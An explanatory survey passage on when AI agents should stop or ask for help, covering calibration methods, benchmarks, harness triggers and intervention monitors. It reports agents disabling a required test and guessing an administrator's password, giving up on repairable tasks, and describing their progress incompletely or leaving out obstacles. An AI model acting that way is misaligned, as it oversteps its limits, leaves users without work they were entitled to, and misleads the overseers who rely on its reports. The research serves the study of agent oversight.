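4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person halts the robot if the right option is missing.

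To set the threshold, the researchers collect *N* situations, mark the correct option in each, and record the model's score for that option. To keep the error rate at or below ε, they sort these scores from highest to lowest and use the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold.

Suppose there are nine examples, ε is 20%, and the correct options scored 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.10. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.30. A user then asks the agent in the folder example to archive "the March file".

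| Inbox | Scores of the five options | Options kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One March file | 0.93, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | The agent moves the file |
| Two March files | 0.52, 0.41, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 | 2 | The agent asks which one |

The method is guaranteed to keep the correct option with probability at least 1 − ε. If the new case comes from the same source as the nine examples, its correct option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of scoring at least as high as the eighth-ranked example.

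This argument works even if the model's scores are poor. A weak model gives the correct options low scores in the examples, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often. But the new cases have to resemble the examples, and the person has to answer correctly. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a robot could meet it while failing every time on a rare kind of task.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one case and use the lowest score among its correct steps.

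They tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, never asks | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, never asks | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The robots' plans met the targets, but the robots needed a lot of help. The sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of its trials. A simpler rule that treated the model's probabilities as accurate required help at 72% of steps to produce equally good plans.

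In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. The guarantee assumes that the model's text input fully describes the surroundings and that the robot can carry out the action it chooses, so it does not cover actions that fail.

### Later systems for longer tasks

In KnowNo's multi-step examples, every earlier action was correct, so they do not cover an agent that has already made a mistake. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addresses this by testing each candidate threshold on complete robot runs, including any mistakes. *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives each turn its own threshold and error budget, and adds the answer "Can't Answer" for when the budget runs out.

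Other researchers give the agent an explicit option to quit, without a statistical guarantee. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that this option made agents substantially safer on a benchmark of simulated tools, with little loss of helpfulness.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how such an option affects programming agents. They added faults to 102 repair tasks, including six kinds that only a person could clear, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. For each fault, they defined the evidence from which an agent should conclude that it is stuck. For the locked folder, the agent must have had an edit refused and must also have either checked who owns the folder or tried to change its permissions and been refused.

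Eight models worked on the tasks with and without a tool that ends the run and sends a person a request for help.

| Runs with a fault that only a person could clear | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agent collected enough evidence that it was stuck | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average number of tool calls after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Agent used up its 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Agent made an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

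The unsafe requests included guessing an administrator's password and disabling the test the agent was supposed to pass. The researchers detected no such requests before the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. Even without the new tool, agents could stop honestly by ending a run and marking the result as unverified. The tool also came with instructions on when to use it, which may explain part of the improvement.

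*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports a similar failure to act on evidence. Its agents answered questions using a source that no longer returned useful results, and they rarely stopped even after judging the results useless.

Agents also fail to ask when a person has information they need. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 database and programming tasks and made three to five details in each one missing, ambiguous or contradictory. A simulated colleague supplied the correct detail if the agent asked about it. The table counts a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

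| | Solved with all information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |

One open gap is enough to fail a task, so missed questions compound as errors do. If Opus asked about each gap in a database task with 61.2% probability, independently of the others, it would close all four gaps of a typical task in about 14% of attempts. With three attempts per task, it would close all four at least once in 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% it solved.

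Agents can't find most of these gaps by reading the request. When Opus had the task description but no access to the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, which helped it solve more tasks.

### Confident and wrong

The main objection to KnowNo's method is that a silent failure leaves the agent confident. If the agent tries to move the March file and the move fails without an error, the agent believes all three files are in the archive. It might give "delete the inbox" a score of 0.97 and every other option almost nothing. Only that option would reach the threshold, so the agent would delete the inbox without asking.

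Adding silent failures to the calibration examples does not solve this. Suppose 10% of the examples contain one, and the model gives the correct action a score of 0.02 in each. If ε is 15%, the method can meet its guarantee even though the agent goes wrong after every silent failure. If ε is 5%, the threshold has to fall to 0.02, and the agent will also ask about many steps where nothing is wrong.

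*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a rule for when a small model should hand a task to a stronger one, based on the small model's estimate of its own chance of success. According to the proof, the rule's benefit depends on whether these estimates are calibrated, so that the model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks it rates at 70%.

Agents have done badly at stopping or asking when uncertain. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A separate copy of the same model then inspected each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

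| | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A harness could correct for estimates that are always too high if failures still scored lower than successes, but here they hardly did. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, GPT's reviewer rated the correct one higher 58% of the time, Claude's 55% and Gemini's 51%, compared with 50% by chance.

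Doubt during the work was no more useful. Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it was about the same in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed. In tests on four models, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, when its stated confidence at each step matched the eventual outcome. Across three simulated environments, the chance that the model gave higher confidence to a step from a successful run than to one from a failed run rose from 46–58% to 68–85%. In live household tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success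 fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

But the model had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and it showed this from the first step. It was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. A silent failure creates this difference, because the same folder job succeeds if the move works and fails if it doesn't. In two of the three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and the model's output length did better than the trained confidence.

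### A trigger outside the model

A harness can decide when to stop an agent without relying on the agent's confidence. For example, it can list the archive before the deletion and stop the agent if a file is missing. SilentGuard applied this principle when it withheld counts that did not add up.

External evidence can also make an agent's confidence more useful. Rodrigues and colleagues tested computer-aided design agents built on four models. When the agents wrote code without seeing any measurements, DeepSeek-V3.2 stated an average confidence of 99% but got 36% of its parts right. Requiring measurements before the agents could claim completion reduced the calibration error for all four models. For three of them, confidence became a useful guide to whether a part was correct.

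Chen and colleagues tested an outside trigger on Qwen3-Coder-30B, which asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs where it was stuck. The trigger was a simple program that checked the tools' outputs for patterns such as a refused edit followed by a refused change of permissions. When it found one, it reminded the model to review its remaining options and provided a partly completed help request.

| 102 new programming tasks | Without the program | With the program |
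|---|---|---|
| Stuck runs in which the agent asked for help | 16.3% | 42.5% |
| Stuck runs repaired after help arrived | 7.6% | 21.8% |
| Tasks solved when there was no fault | 50.3% | 49.0% |

In this test, a script removed the fault as soon as the agent asked, so help was faster and more reliable than it would usually be. The program also responds only to visible errors, so it would miss a failed move that printed nothing. To catch that failure, the harness has to fetch new evidence, which takes extra work and, like any other check, can miss things.

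An approach that uses fewer resources is to ask a second copy of the model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work is correct. In one case that Kaddour and colleagues describe, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. Bug-hunting seemed to help Claude and Gemini separate good solutions from bad ones, though the differences could be due to chance. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for both, so the new prompt made it more cautious but no better at telling them apart.

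### Errors that agents repair themselves

Stopping an agent as soon as something goes wrong can end a run needlessly, because many agents recover without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and had reopened the airline's page three steps later.

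| | Errors repaired without help | Median time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop and browser tasks (OSWorld) | 54.8% | 2 steps |
| Website tasks (Online-Mind2Web) | 32.8% | 3 steps |

A harness that stopped at the first error would have prevented these recoveries and the successes that followed. Agents that repaired all their errors completed 60.0% of their tasks. Those that repaired only some completed 18.0%, about the same as those that repaired none (20.6%).

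These errors were often visible on the agent's screen, as the misplaced text was. Agents probably recover less often from silent failures, since they have less reason to look for a problem.

The model, the time since the error, and the agent's earlier repairs all help to separate errors that agents repair from those that last. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6%. Most repairs came within a few steps, although the longest took 78. Agents that had already repaired an error repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. They may have learned from the first repair, or that type of error may be easy to fix.

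Duan and colleagues combined such information in a program that predicts, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will repair it. The program uses the model's identity and the last five steps, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Its average results on 238 test errors imply that it flagged about 65 of the 94 lasting errors and about 30 of the 144 that the agents repaired. Waiting a few steps and checking again might remove some of these false alarms.

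They did not test what happens when someone acts on the predictions. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effects of intervening by replaying 1,864 runs of two models. At every step before the last, they tried four kinds of help, such as telling the agent to reflect or having a stronger model choose the next action, then let the run finish.

Stepping in to help an agent often made it do worse. Among AppWorld runs that would have succeeded without help, stepping in at a random point lowered the average completion rate by up to 14 percentage points for one model and 32 for the other. Measures of the model's uncertainty identified failing runs moderately well but were of little use for choosing where to step in. The best measure had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of help at each step.

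The researchers then trained a monitor on the measured benefits and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. It improved results in all 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. On household tasks, one model's score rose from 52.5% to 78.4% when the monitor could restart a finished run from an earlier step, but on AppWorld the same model's score rose only from 65.5% to 66.5%.

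In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also found that interfering too often can cancel the benefit. Their controller chooses between asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. Results depended closely on how often the controller overruled the agent. The best version returned control to the agent for the rest of the task after making the same choice three times in a row. This version raised the overall score by up to 0.0575.

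### Giving up too soon

Some agents stop when they could have continued. In the ComplexMCP tests, Li and colleagues saw agents abandon tasks after mistaking temporary tool errors for permanent ones, a pattern they call "strategic defeatism". It was most common in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. GPT-5.1 often gave up after errors it could have resolved, and it completed 19.1% of the tasks. It averaged 2.6 valid tool calls per task, compared with about ten for the human testers. It also made the fewest unwanted changes of any model tested, probably in part because it took so few actions.

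Giving an agent a tool for requesting help can encourage it to give up too early. When Chen and colleagues added such a tool, GPT-5.6 Terra handed over nine tasks without attempting any repair, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%, though some of that drop may be chance. If repeating the action is safe, a harness could reduce such losses by requiring a retry before it accepts a request for help.

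### What a good stop leaves behind

An agent that stops should leave the world in a safe state. If the folder agent stops after moving January and February, the user still has all three files, but if it stops after deleting the inbox, March may be gone. Stopping in the middle of an operation can also create problems, as when Grigorev's canceled Terraform run left duplicates.

An agent that stops safely should also preserve its useful work. If it has repaired a program but can't run the tests, Chen and colleagues expect it to save the repair and report that the repair is unverified.

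The user also needs a truthful account of what remains to be done. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra grade 3,149 requests for help. In nearly all of them, the agent identified the fault and the help it needed, but in 35.7% it described its own progress incompletely, for example by omitting what it had already changed or tested. 74.1% of the requests contained enough information for someone to act on. Kimi K2.5 requested help in 82.0% of the runs where it was stuck, but only 52.7% of its requests were good enough. Terra gave its own requests the highest marks, so it may have favored its own style, even though it was not told which model had written each request.

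Newer models still fail to report some obstacles. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. If an agent doesn't mention a missing file, the user is misinformed about the work even when the agent's belief is correct.

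Chen and colleagues recommend that the form for requesting help include specific fields for saved changes, unfinished work and what the agent has verified. A harness could fill in much of this from its own log of tool calls, so the account would depend less on what the agent mentions.
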